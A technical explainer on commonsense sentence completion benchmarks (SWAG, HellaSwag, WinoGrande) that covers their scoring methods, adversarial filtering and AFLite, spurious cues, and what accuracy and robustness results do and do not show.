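# Stress-testing commonsense sentence completion benchmarks: harder versions, spurious cues and robustness

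## What sentence completion tests ask and how they are scored

A commonsense sentence completion benchmark is a multiple-choice test for language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots. Each question briefly describes an everyday situation, called the context, and offers several endings. One ending is correct and the rest are distractors. Researchers use the tests to find out whether a model has the everyday knowledge that lets people anticipate what happens next. The best known are SWAG, from 2018, and its 2019 successor HellaSwag. Models soon came close to human accuracy on SWAG, and researchers have been building harder versions of such tests ever since. Scores usually fall on a harder version, often for unclear reasons. The model's ability may be brittle, the new task may be harder for everyone, the new questions may be faulty, or the evaluators may have changed how they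 mark the answers.

In an example from *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), the context is "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano", and the next sentence begins with "She". The four possible endings are that she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll, smiles with someone as music plays, is in the crowd watching dancers, or "nervously sets her fingers on the keys".

A person picks the fourth ending at once, because someone who has just sat down at an instrument in front of an audience is about to play it. The third ending clashes with the context, since a woman on stage is not in the crowd. The second is possible but less likely. This is typical of the format, in which the correct ending has to be the one a person would expect but need not follow logically from the context.

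*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with the activity label "Shaving", in which a bearded man talks to a camera and pulls faces. In the correct ending, he "holds up a razor and begins shaving his face". In the other three, he scrubs the floor beside a washer and dryer, wipes somebody's face, which leads into another man playing another person's flute, or eats on a ladder while still talking. The context doesn't mention a razor, so a person finds the answer partly by knowing what bearded men do in front of cameras and partly by ruling out the other endings as absurd.

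### The two datasets

SWAG consists of about 113,000 questions built from pairs of consecutive video captions. The context is the first caption plus the noun phrase that opens the second, and the correct ending is the rest of the second caption, which describes what really happened next in the video. The captions come from ActivityNet Captions, which describes YouTube clips of 203 kinds of activity, such as gymnastics or guitar playing, and the Large Scale Movie Description Challenge, which contains audio descriptions and scripts of films. A language model wrote the distractors, a set of simple classifiers removed the distractors they could identify, and crowd workers checked the rest.

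HellaSwag keeps the ActivityNet captions, drops the films and adds passages from WikiHow, an online how-to manual. Of its 70,000 questions, 25,000 come from ActivityNet and 45,000 from WikiHow. The WikiHow questions have contexts of up to three sentences of advice and endings of up to two. Their endings average 41 tokens, compared with 13 for ActivityNet (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a model processes text). In one question, taken from an article on excuses for unfinished homework, the context is advice to blame technology. BERT-Large, a Google model from 2018, preferred an ending in which the pupil is flying at high speed on a plane and needs a traffic report.

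Both datasets offer four endings per question, so blind guessing gets 25%. Human accuracy is 88% on SWAG and 95.6% on HellaSwag, though the HellaSwag figure comes from a majority vote of five crowd workers, which is usually more accurate than one person. BERT-Large reached 86.7% on SWAG's validation questions and 47.3% on HellaSwag's test questions.

### Log-likelihood scoring

In 2018 and 2019, researchers trained each model on the benchmark's own training questions before testing it. The model learned to score each ending paired with its context, and the highest-scoring ending was its answer. Most current evaluations skip that training, and HellaSwag came with no official procedure for testing models without it. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, count it among the benchmarks that other people had to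 adapt for today's models. Two methods of scoring models without this training are now common.

Log-likelihood scoring relies on what a language model does anyway, which is to assign a probability to every possible next token. The evaluator attaches one ending to the context and runs the model over the whole text. For each token of the ending, the evaluator reads off the probability that the model gave to that token on the basis of everything before it, takes the logarithm, and adds the logarithms up. For a context *x* and an ending *y* of *m* tokens, the summed score is

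$$S_{\text{sum}}(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The evaluator repeats this for the other three endings, giving the model one ending at a time, and takes the ending with the highest score as the model's answer.

Since a probability is at most 1, its logarithm is at most 0, and every extra token can only pull the sum down or leave it where it was. Long endings therefore start at a disadvantage. The usual remedy is to divide by length:

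$$S_{\text{norm}}(y) = \frac{S_{\text{sum}}(y)}{\text{length}(y)}$$

Length can be measured in tokens or bytes (in plain English text, one byte per letter or space). *Multiple choice normalization*, a note from the research group EleutherAI, explains that bytes are preferable because two models may split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and their per-token scores would then differ even if both gave the sentence the same probability. EleutherAI's widely used evaluation library reports accuracy under the summed score as "acc" and under the byte-normalised score as "acc_norm".

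The choice can change the answer. Take an invented example, with invented probabilities and each word treated as one token. The context is "A man fills a kettle and puts it on the stove. He", and two of the endings are these:

| Ending | Probability of each token | Summed score | Per token | Per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| falls asleep | 0.04, 0.5 | −3.91 | −1.96 | −0.33 |
| waits for the water to boil | 0.05, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | −5.04 | −0.84 | −0.19 |

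Under the summed score, the model's answer is "falls asleep", because −3.91 is higher than −5.04. Under both normalised scores, its answer is the sensible ending, although the model's knowledge is the same in every column.

Dividing an ending's score by its length often over-corrects and favours long endings instead, according to *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*. Scores also depend on wording, because a model spreads its probability over all the ways of saying a thing. The correct answer "computer" loses some probability to "PC", even when "PC" is not among the options. *Surface Form Competition* is named after this effect. An alternative scoring rule subtracts the score that the ending gets without the context, which shows how much the context raised the ending's probability. This is arguably closer to what a completion test is meant to measure, but Biderman and colleagues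 describe it as nonstandard.

### Generation scoring

In generation scoring, the evaluator shows the model the context and all four endings, asks for the number of the best one, and reads the model's written answer. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2026) used both this method and log-likelihood scoring on HellaSwag in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* In their sample question, a man is sitting on a roof, and the endings have him wrapping skis, ripping off tiles, holding a Rubik's cube or pulling up roofing. A model that sees the whole list can compare the two endings about roofs directly. It can also choose the least implausible ending when none is good.

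Generation scoring can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format, since the model must follow the instruction and the evaluator's software must find the answer in the model's output. Chizhov and colleagues used this method only for their two models with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because small models often fail to answer in the required form. Evaluators have to use it for many commercial models, because the companies do not release the token probabilities that the other method needs.

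The scoring method determines which of those two larger models does better on the same HellaSwag questions. Qwen 2.5 32B scored 84% under log-likelihood scoring and 92% under generation scoring, while OLMo 2 32B scored 87% and 86%. Biderman and colleagues found larger swings on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, when they listed the options in the prompt and compared the probabilities of the answer letters instead of the answer texts. Mistral-7B rose from 50.1% to 72.4%, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. If a "harder version" of the test had also introduced the second format, Falcon's drop would have looked like a lack of robustness.

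### What a score can support

People cite these scores to support different claims. The most modest claim is about original accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly on the unmodified benchmark. When a model has trained on the benchmark's training questions, original accuracy indicates how well it will do on more questions made in the same way from the same source. For a model trained on a large part of the web, it is harder to say what "the same source" means.

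A stronger claim is that the model would still answer correctly if the questions changed. Robustness is the degree to which it does so under changes that someone with the tested knowledge should be able to handle. Distribution shift is any mismatch, intended or not, between the data a model learned from and the data it is tested on.

HellaSwag includes a small test of this kind. Half of its test questions come from activities and how-to topics that do not occur in the training questions. People do about as well on these as on familiar topics (95.7% against 95.6%), so the change meets the condition in the definition. BERT-Large's accuracy dropped from 49.7% on familiar topics to 45.0% on unfamiliar ones, which is decent evidence of a modest robustness problem.

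Larger drops can have more than one cause. Zellers and colleagues also tested a BERT-Large trained on SWAG on the HellaSwag validation set, where it scored 34.6%, 52 points below its 86.7% on SWAG. A BERT-Large trained on HellaSwag itself gets only 46.7% on the same validation set. Roughly 40 of the 52 points therefore reflect a dataset that is harder for BERT whatever it trains on, because its builders chose distractors that fooled BERT. The other 12 or so come from training on SWAG instead of HellaSwag.

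The most ambitious claim is that a high score shows commonsense knowledge. This depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The HellaSwag paper distinguished solving a dataset from solving the underlying task, and argued that BERT had solved the SWAG dataset but not the task. Chizhov and colleagues have since made a similar criticism of HellaSwag, calling it a weak proxy for commonsense reasoning.

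Robustness is not enough to establish this last claim. A model that ignores the context and picks whichever ending reads most like normal English would give the same answers even if every context were reworded. It would therefore look robust without knowing anything about pianos.

### Current scores and uses

Scores rose quickly on the official HellaSwag leaderboard, which Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues set up for the hidden test questions. BERT-Large scored 47.3% in May 2019, and Facebook's RoBERTa had reached 85.2% by July. The HellaSwag paper had estimated that human-level performance would take a billion hours on a single graphics card, unless algorithms improved. In March 2023 the base version of GPT-4, given ten solved examples, scored 95.3%, within a third of a point of the human figure. It was still first when the leaderboard closed to submissions in November 2024.

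Recent open models score lower than that. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists 88.0% for its largest base model (one not yet trained to follow instructions), which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and 86.4% for the previous generation. *K2-V2* (2025) reports scores between 84.8% and 88.0% for base models of 32 to 72 billion parameters from several developers. The gap does not show that GPT-4 had more common sense than these later models, because DeepSeek ran its own internal evaluation with no solved examples in the prompt, and the Qwen result above shows that the scoring method alone can change a score by eight points.

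K2-V2's scores suggest that HellaSwag no longer distinguishes much among large models. Over the model's later training stages, its score rose from 27.8% to 91.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 68.4% to 83.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Its HellaSwag score fell from 87.8% to 86.0%.

Small models have more room to improve on HellaSwag. *HobbyLM* (2026) reports a score of 43.7% for a one-billion-parameter model built on a hobbyist's budget. The eight models with one to two billion parameters that Chizhov and colleagues tested scored between 41% and 69%. *MobileMoE* (2026) includes HellaSwag in its evaluation of models meant to run on phones and similar devices, and *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) uses it to check whether a change in a model's internal design reduces its capability. Developers also use such scores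 to choose among sources of training data. Although Chizhov and colleagues criticize HellaSwag, they accept that it may give a useful engineering signal when combined with other benchmarks.

That signal nearly disappears in the smallest models. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compares six ways of training a model with 60 million parameters. The HellaSwag scores range from 26.9% to 28.0%, barely above guessing, and each has a standard error of about 0.45 points. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar problem at 150 million parameters. Scores on individual benchmarks vary too much to separate training methods reliably, so the main evidence has to come from how well the model predicts unseen text.

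## Adversarial filtering: choosing wrong endings that fool a model

The correct endings in SWAG come from real captions, but a person or a program has to write the wrong ones. In the story cloze task, an earlier test, people wrote them. A model reads the first four sentences of a short story and chooses between two final sentences, both written by the same crowd worker. In one story, John acts silly to attract a girl at work, she tells him to grow up, and he admits that he wanted her to like him. In the coherent ending, she finds this charming and gives him a second chance, while in the incoherent one, John is happy about being rejected.

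Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a simple classifier on the endings without the stories, using only each ending's length and short sequences of words and letters. It chose the right ending 72.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best published system was only about two points better. The wrong endings were slightly shorter (8.47 words on average, against 8.75), had fewer pronouns and used more negative words such as "hates". The test's designers had one person write both endings of each pair so that personal style could not give the answer away, and nine baseline methods had scored near chance. The differences remained because people write differently when they are asked to make a story go wrong.

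Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found the same problem in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence makes another true, false or neither. On SNLI, a large dataset for this task, a classifier that saw only the second sentence got 67% right, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer. Second sentences containing "nobody" or "no" tended to be false, as did those about cats, probably because so many of the photos used to build the dataset showed dogs.

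For SWAG, Zellers and colleagues, including two members of the story cloze group, had a language model write the wrong endings instead. A language model can produce a thousand endings for each context, but its text also has recognisable patterns. Their method, adversarial filtering (AF), chooses endings that a classifier cannot tell from real ones.

### A dataset that is adversarial for a model

The SWAG paper defines the goal before the method. Take a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, and a family of classifiers $f$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Set one example aside, train on all the others, and measure the error on the one set aside. Then do the same for every example and take the average:

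$$I(\mathcal{D}, f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_{\theta_i^{\star}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big), \qquad \theta_i^{\star} = \arg\min_{\theta} L\big(f_{\theta}, \mathcal{D}\setminus\{(x_i, y_i)\}\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of error, and $\theta_i^{\star}$ are the parameters that best fit every example except $i$. The dataset is adversarial for $f$ if $I$ is high, meaning that what a classifier of this family learns from the other examples helps it little with the one left out.

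This definition is narrower than the word "adversarial" suggests, because it covers only one family of classifiers and tests them on a held-out example from the same source as the training examples. It also doesn't require the questions to have good answers. A dataset with a random answer key would be adversarial for every classifier, because there would be nothing to learn. People therefore need to check the output of adversarial filtering.

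### One round of filtering

Nobody can compute the best set of distractors directly, because changing the distractors of one question also changes what a classifier learns about all the others. Zellers and colleagues worked towards it in small steps. For each context, their language model wrote 1,023 different endings, and nine of these made up the current selection. They then repeated the following round:

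1. Split the contexts at random into a training part (80%) and a test part (20%).
2. Train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from the current distractors.
3. For each context in the test part, score the real ending and the nine distractors. A distractor is easy if it scores below the real ending.
4. Replace two of the easy distractors with unused endings, written for the same context, that score higher.
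5. Start again with a fresh split and a newly trained classifier, until the classifiers' accuracy stops falling.

In this invented example, the context is "A man pours batter into a hot pan. He", which is in the test part. A higher score means the classifier rates the ending as more like a real caption. The table shows the real ending, four of the nine distractors, and two endings from the unused supply.

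| Ending | Score | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| waits a minute and flips the pancake (real) | 2.1 | stays |
| slides the pan under his shirt | 2.6 | stays, because it beats the real ending |
| folds the eggs into the window | 1.8 | easy, but stays this time |
| is a man in the pan with a | 0.3 | easy, leaves |
| pours the the pan on the pan | −0.4 | easy, leaves |
| turns up the heat and zips the batter shut (unused) | 2.9 | enters |
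| smiles at the stove and sits on it (unused) | 1.2 | enters |

Filtering replaces two clumsily worded endings with two that are fluent but nonsensical. A person still picks the pancake ending at once, but the classifier can no longer easily rule out two wrong endings by their clumsy wording.

The last row shows a small inconsistency in the SWAG paper. The pseudo-code requires only that a new ending score higher than the one it replaces, and 1.2 is higher than 0.3. According to the text, the classifier must get the new ending wrong, which would rule out any score below 2.1. Under the looser rule, an ending that is still easy for the classifier can be added and later replaced.

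The repeated training matters because the filter can overcorrect. Suppose a classifier has learned that generated endings repeat words. The filter then brings in endings without repetition, and eventually the distractors may repeat words less than real captions do, which is also a clue. The next classifier can learn this reversed clue, and the filter then corrects in the other direction. Gururangan and colleagues warned of a similar effect in their own field, where deleting every false sentence that contains "no" would make the word a sign that a sentence is not false.

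A context falls in the test part about once every five rounds. Over SWAG's first 100 rounds, each context was therefore in the test part about 20 times, which allowed up to 40 replacements.

### The four stylistic classifiers

SWAG's filter used four classifiers that were simple even by the standards of 2018. The first used the lengths of the context and the ending, and several measures of how predictable the text was to a language model. One of these was the probability of the ending's last token, included because the generator stopped at 25 tokens and sometimes broke off mid-phrase. The second averaged vectors representing the words in the second sentence, ignoring their order. The third used runs of two to five words. The fourth processed the second sentence in order, but with every word outside the 100 most common replaced by its part of speech, so it could learn about grammar but very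 little about subject matter. A small network combined the four into one score.

This ensemble's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Zellers and colleagues used only the first classifier for the first 100 rounds, to save time. Accuracy fell sharply only after they added the other three.

The SWAG team deliberately restricted the filter to style and chose not to filter for endings that are improbable after any context, such as "rides a horse using a hose". This is arguably a flaw, because a reader with common sense can reject some SWAG distractors without seeing the context. It also complicates the later argument about what BERT had learned.

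### The human check

Some generated endings fool a classifier because they are good endings. In the last step of SWAG's construction, a crowd worker saw each context with the real ending and five of the nine surviving distractors. The worker rated every ending as likely, unlikely or gibberish and picked the best two. Workers rated a third of the generated endings as likely, compared with 80% of the real ones.

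Workers ranked the real ending in their top two in 73.7% of cases. The team added those questions to the dataset after removing any gibberish endings and the generated ending that was also in the top two. When a worker ranked a generated ending first and the real one second, the team also made an extra training question with the generated ending as the correct answer, but never did this for the validation or test questions. After a trial of 1,000 questions, they used one worker per question. The dataset cost $23,000, about 20 cents a question.

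### How SWAG fell

The best model in the SWAG paper, ESIM+ELMo, answered 59.2% of the test questions correctly, compared with 88% for a majority vote of five crowd workers. The paper warned that subtle traces probably remained, and suggested running adversarial filtering again once better models existed.

That happened within about two months. *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model, reported that BERT-Large scored 86.3% on the test questions, 27 points above ESIM+ELMo. OpenAI's first GPT model scored 78.0%. The human score comes from only 100 questions and has a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so BERT was practically level with people.

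Zellers and colleagues investigated the result in the HellaSwag paper. They trained BERT-Large on damaged versions of SWAG and tested it on questions damaged in the same way:

| What BERT-Large saw | Accuracy on SWAG |
|---|---|
| Context and endings | 86.7% |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with the words of each ending shuffled | 60.4% |

Shuffling the words of the endings but keeping the context intact lowered BERT's accuracy by less than ten points. In the bottom row, BERT saw only the shuffled endings, without the context, and still did slightly better than ESIM+ELMo did with the context and unshuffled endings. In the original SWAG paper, models that saw only the endings reached about 43%. The cues were in the dataset from the start, but the earlier models could not use them.

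Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) independently ran the endings-only test in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*. Their BERT model scored 70.0% without the context and 80.9% with it. They also read the generated endings and found repeated words and other signs of machine writing, despite the filtering.

### Why the generator matters

To test whether a stronger filter would help, Zellers and colleagues ran AF on video captions again with BERT-Large as the classifier. BERT's accuracy fell at first but leveled off at about 75% when the endings came from SWAG's own generator, an LSTM (an older type of neural network that processes text one token at a time). It dropped below 30% when the endings came from a GPT model fine-tuned to write them.

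AF can only choose among the endings the generator supplies. If every ending for a context has a trace that BERT can detect, any nine that AF selects will have one too. In the pancake example, AF could then replace "pours the the pan" only with similarly garbled endings, not with fluent nonsense.

Even fluent text from recent models can give its label away. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes an experiment in which language models replaced the crowd workers who had written sentences for SNLI. A BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's human-written second sentences got 72% right on SNLI's own evaluation questions and 88% on the questions written by GPT-4. The experiment didn't use an adversarial filter, so it shows what a filter would have to remove but doesn't test whether a filter could remove it.

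*PerCoR* (2025), a Persian sentence completion benchmark, takes its distractors from the real endings of other questions instead of generating them. A ranking formula finds candidates that resemble the question, and the benchmark's builders tuned the formula's two weights according to how well a language model did on the resulting questions. They note that this makes the questions harder but does not guarantee the dataset's quality. A real ending borrowed from a similar question could also fit its new context.

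### Building HellaSwag

HellaSwag uses the stronger pair throughout, with GPT as the generator and BERT-Large as the filter. The filter again kept nine distractors per context for the video captions, but five for WikiHow, because GPT produced fewer good endings at the greater length.

Zellers and colleagues tried WikiHow endings of one, two and three sentences. BERT's accuracy started between 70% and 90% in each case, and filtering lowered it to about 35%, 40% and 50% respectively. Longer endings give a classifier more evidence and the generator more chances to make a mistake that a person will notice, such as the advice to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. They settled on two sentences, a length in what they called a "Goldilocks" zone, where people find the generated text ridiculous but the best classifiers often can't tell it from real text.

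Crowd workers then judged the endings in several rounds. After each round, the team kept the three wrong endings that workers liked least and drew two new ones for the next worker. After the last round, the team kept the questions on which it expected workers to agree most, which also removed contexts whose real ending people disliked. The next table compares accuracy before these rounds replaced any endings with accuracy on the final test questions.

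| Source | BERT-Large, before | People, before | BERT-Large, final | People, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video captions | 25.5% | 60% | 51.7% | 94.0% |
| WikiHow | 41.1% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 96.5% |

On the video captions, the filter alone lowered BERT's accuracy to chance level, but people also got four in ten questions wrong. BERT's accuracy doubled after the team replaced the endings that people found convincing and dropped the most disputed questions. The two BERT columns are not perfectly comparable, because the final model trained for longer and half of its test questions came from unfamiliar topics. Still, a large part of the difficulty that AF added to the captions was difficulty for people as well as BERT. On WikiHow, people had little trouble even before the replacements.

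### HellaSwag's first results

BERT-Large scored 47.3%, compared with 95.6% for people, 41.7% for GPT and 33.3% for ESIM+ELMo, which had scored 59.2% on SWAG. BERT-Large did best of the models tested even though it had been used to filter the wrong endings. This is unexpected because filtering usually lowers the score of the model used as the filter most. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found this pattern with a related method in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*.

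The 48-point gap between people and BERT partly reflects how the team chose the questions. They kept endings that misled BERT, discarded endings that misled people, then measured both on what was left. The gap is real for these 70,000 questions, but it would probably be smaller on completions that nobody had selected in this way. The results are also from 2018 and 2019, and later models have closed nearly all of the gap.

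### Style or common sense

Zellers and colleagues concluded that models like BERT are "rapid surface learners", which pick up the regularities of a particular dataset during training and do not show robust commonsense reasoning. Their evidence included the results on the damaged versions of SWAG and the transfer test, in which a BERT trained on SWAG scored 34.6% on HellaSwag overall and 28%, barely above chance, on its WikiHow questions. In the other direction, a BERT trained on HellaSwag, which has no film captions, still scored 69% on the film captions in SWAG.

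The WikiHow result is good evidence that training on SWAG had taught BERT little of general use, but weaker evidence about what BERT knew. This is because WikiHow endings are longer than video captions and give advice instead of describing a scene, and their distractors are the ones that misled BERT during filtering. Even a BERT trained on HellaSwag got only 43% on the same WikiHow validation questions.

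BERT's learning curve on SWAG also has two possible explanations. After training on only 64 questions, BERT beat the 59% accuracy that ESIM+ELMo reached with the full training set, but it needed around 16,000 to approach human accuracy. If BERT already had enough knowledge of everyday life and only had to learn the test's format, one would expect it to need fewer. The slow improvement could mean that BERT was learning the dataset's quirks, or equally that it needed many examples before it could apply its knowledge to the task.

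The endings-only score of 74.8% may be less damaging than it looks, because it comes from a BERT that was also trained without the context and could learn only from the endings. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) argues that such a result doesn't show that the ordinary model ignores the context. It compares the partial-input model to a person taught from examples with the relevant part missing, who will learn to cheat even though someone given complete examples may learn the task properly.

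They tested this on natural language inference with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They took questions that a model could answer without the first sentence and built 600 new ones by rewriting that sentence so that the correct answer changed. The second sentence, which contained the cue, stayed the same. For example, a girl walking an ox through a green field became a girl riding an ox across the Sahara, so "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" went from false to true. A model that relied on the cue would keep giving the old answer. RoBERTa gave the new one at least 75% of the time in seven of the eight kinds of edit. In the eighth, where the answer changed from "neither" to "true", it did so 42% of the time. A later and broader study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that models with access to the full question may still rely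 on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

The same edit would work on SWAG, which Srikanth and Rudinger did not test. For example, changing the context of the piano question to "In the audience, a woman takes a seat" would make "is in the crowd, watching the dancers" the right ending. A BERT model that relied only on the endings would still choose the one in which she sets her fingers on the keys.

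The endings-only score is also not a pure measure of style, because common sense can help with some questions even without the context. SWAG's filter did not remove implausible endings. Zellers and colleagues had asked workers why the real ending was better than a wrong one that ESIM+ELMo had chosen. In 14% of the answers, the reason was that the wrong ending would be implausible in any context, and in 18% it was that the ending was malformed. Those shares describe one weaker model's mistakes, not all distractors. The result with shuffled endings also weakens the case that BERT used common sense, although "horse", "riding" and "hose" are an odd combination in any order.

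Giving BERT the context cut its error rate by nearly half, from 25.2% to 13.3%. Trichelair and colleagues found a gap of similar size in their test and took it as a sign that BERT had some understanding of the situations described.

The HellaSwag paper was therefore right that a high SWAG score did not require much common sense, since BERT could get most of its score from the endings alone. But the paper did not show that BERT lacked common sense, or that BERT ignored the context when given one.

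### Difficulty and robustness

AF makes a dataset hard for the kind of model that does the filtering, on questions from the same source as the training questions. The HellaSwag paper tests how far this difficulty carries over to other models, using WikiHow questions without the human check. Filtering with SWAG's old stylistic classifiers hardly lowered BERT-Large's accuracy. When the filter was BERT-Base, a version of the same model with a third as many parameters, BERT-Large still reached 63%, compared with roughly 40% when it was its own filter. Zellers and colleagues stressed that 63% was far from solving the task.

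Adversarial filtering does not directly test robustness. It never takes a question that a model can answer and changes it in a way that shouldn't trouble a competent person. It replaces one set of wrong endings with another, and the test questions still resemble the training questions. A model could do well on the filtered test by using cues that BERT missed, just as BERT used cues to do well on SWAG.

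HellaSwag tests robustness separately with questions on unfamiliar topics, and the official leaderboard shows that overall accuracy can rise a lot with little change in robustness. BERT-Large scored 4.7 points lower on unfamiliar topics than on familiar ones. RoBERTa scored 38 points higher overall, but its gap was nearly as wide, with 87.3% on familiar topics and 83.1% on unfamiliar ones. The base version of GPT-4 shows no such gap, scoring 94.8% on familiar topics and 95.7% on unfamiliar ones. But GPT-4 saw ten solved examples instead of the whole training set, so the topics familiar to BERT and RoBERTa were not especially familiar to it, and the comparison no longer measures the same thing.

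## Removing easy questions, and whether the harder set compares models fairly

Adversarial filtering works by swapping in new wrong endings, which some commonsense tests don't allow. Each question in the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 written by experts, is about which of two things named in a sentence a pronoun refers to, so there are no other wrong answers to swap in. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" is the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" becomes the suitcase. By 2019 language models were getting about 90% on a variant of this test. In *WINOGRANDE*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) built a much larger successor and made it harder by deleting questions, using a method they called AFLite, for lightweight adversarial filtering.

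Crowd workers wrote 77,000 questions for WinoGrande in pairs, called twins, which are nearly identical but have opposite answers. Three other workers checked each question, and the team kept the 53,000 that most checkers answered correctly, that had one clearly better option, and that nobody could answer from the few words around the pronoun.

These checks examine one question at a time and can miss patterns that run through the whole dataset. In one pair of questions, a monkey enjoys playing with balls but ignores some blocks "because he found them exciting" in one version and "dull" in the other. The model must decide whether "them" means the balls or the blocks. It can get both right by matching the positive word to what the monkey enjoys and the negative word to what he ignores. If many workers write questions this way, this word matching becomes a spurious cue.

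### How AFLite scores a question

AFLite looks for such patterns without anyone having to name them. For WinoGrande it worked like this:

1. Train RoBERTa briefly on 5,000 of the questions, with another 1,000 to monitor the training, and discard all 6,000.
2. Run the remaining 47,000 or so questions through this partly trained model once, and store the embedding of each (the list of numbers with which the model represents a text).
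3. Draw 10,000 questions at random, train a simple linear classifier to predict the answer from the embedding, and have it answer all the others. Do this 64 times with fresh draws.
4. Give each question a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were correct.
5. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as they score at least 0.75, and go back to step 3. Stop when fewer than 500 questions reach 0.75.

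For a question $e$ with correct answer $y$, let $E(e)$ be the predictions from the classifiers that did not train on it. The score is

$$\text{score}(e) = \frac{|\{p \in E(e) : p = y\}|}{|E(e)|}$$

In the first round, each classifier trains on 10,000 questions and answers the other 37,000, so each question is answered by about 50 of the 64 classifiers. Suppose 43 of 50 classifiers choose "balls" for the monkey question. Its score is 43/50 = 0.86, and AFLite deletes it if that score is among the 500 highest. In another question, Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six, "so he had less time to get ready for school". If 27 of 50 classifiers choose Robert, the score is 0.54 and the question stays. These counts are invented, but AFLite did delete the monkey pair and keep the pair about Robert and Samuel.

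AFLite takes much less compute than adversarial filtering with a model like BERT, which has to be retrained in every round. AFLite runs the large model once, then trains only small classifiers in each round. It also adds no machine-written text, so it can't introduce the traces of machine writing that revealed SWAG's distractors.

AFLite removed about three quarters of the questions, leaving 12,282. It also filters twins separately, so about a third of the remaining questions no longer have their twin. This weakens a useful safeguard, because a model that gives the same answer to both twins must get one of them wrong.

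### How much harder WinoGrande became

RoBERTa answered 79.1% of the filtered WinoGrande test questions correctly and BERT 64.9%, compared with 94.0% for a majority vote of three crowd workers and 50% for guessing. Sakaguchi and colleagues did not report accuracy on an unfiltered test set, so their results don't show how much of the difficulty came from the filter. A RoBERTa model trained on an earlier collection of 1,886 pronoun questions got 83.1% on the original Winograd questions and 58.9% on WinoGrande. But different people wrote the two sets, so the filter may account for only part of the difference.

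The 79.1% score also depends on questions that AFLite had removed. The team released about 31,000 of them as extra training data, and both models trained on these and the 9,248 training questions that AFLite kept. When they trained on the kept questions alone, both scored at chance. A RoBERTa model trained on 10,234 questions, a quarter of the combined set, scored 74.7%.

The filter is designed to produce roughly chance-level performance, since it keeps questions on which learning from the others doesn't help. The success of the combined set is harder to explain if the deleted questions contained only spurious cues, because training on them should then have helped little on test questions without those cues. Either some cues survived the filter, or RoBERTa also learned something about the task from the deleted questions.

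### Does the filter remove cues or just easy questions?

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, gave AFLite a theoretical basis. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the full dataset, $S$ a subset of it, $\Phi$ the embeddings and $\mathcal{M}$ the family of simple classifiers. They define the representation bias $\mathcal{R}$ as the accuracy that such classifiers can be expected to reach on questions in $S$ that they did not train on. The ideal filter would find

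$$\operatorname*{argmin}_{S \subset \mathcal{D},\; |S| \ge n} \mathcal{R}(\Phi, S, \mathcal{M})$$

where $n$ is the smallest acceptable size. There are far too many subsets to check. However, $\mathcal{R}$ is simply the average predictability score of the questions in $S$, so deleting the highest scorers and recomputing is a reasonable shortcut.

A low $\mathcal{R}$ means that simple classifiers fail, but not that the questions they used to get right contained spurious cues. Le Bras and colleagues tested this first on artificial data, where they knew the cue. They arranged points in concentric circles, which no straight line can separate, and gave three quarters of the points extra features that revealed the right class. In the easiest version, AFLite removed the cue and left the task largely intact. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 50.7%, while that of a more flexible classifier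 that could learn the circles fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%.

That result depends on the cue being simple and the task being complicated, which isn't guaranteed in language. RoBERTa's embeddings come from a model that has already begun to learn the task, so a linear classifier may pick up real understanding in them as easily as a spurious cue. For example, AFLite deleted a question from SNLI, the inference dataset whose second sentences can give away the answer, that asks whether "A man smiles" follows from "A man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand". It does follow, and the question is easy because the inference is simple, not because a spurious cue gives away the answer.

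Human accuracy on SNLI suggests that this happened often. The table shows accuracy after filtering with embeddings from three models. The weakest of the three, ESIM with GloVe, is an older network built on fixed word vectors.

| Embeddings used by the filter | RoBERTa | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 92.6% | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| ESIM with GloVe | 78.9% | 74.7% | 82.3% |
| BERT | 71.4% | 61.8% | 80.3% |
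| RoBERTa | 62.6% | 57.0% | 77.8% |

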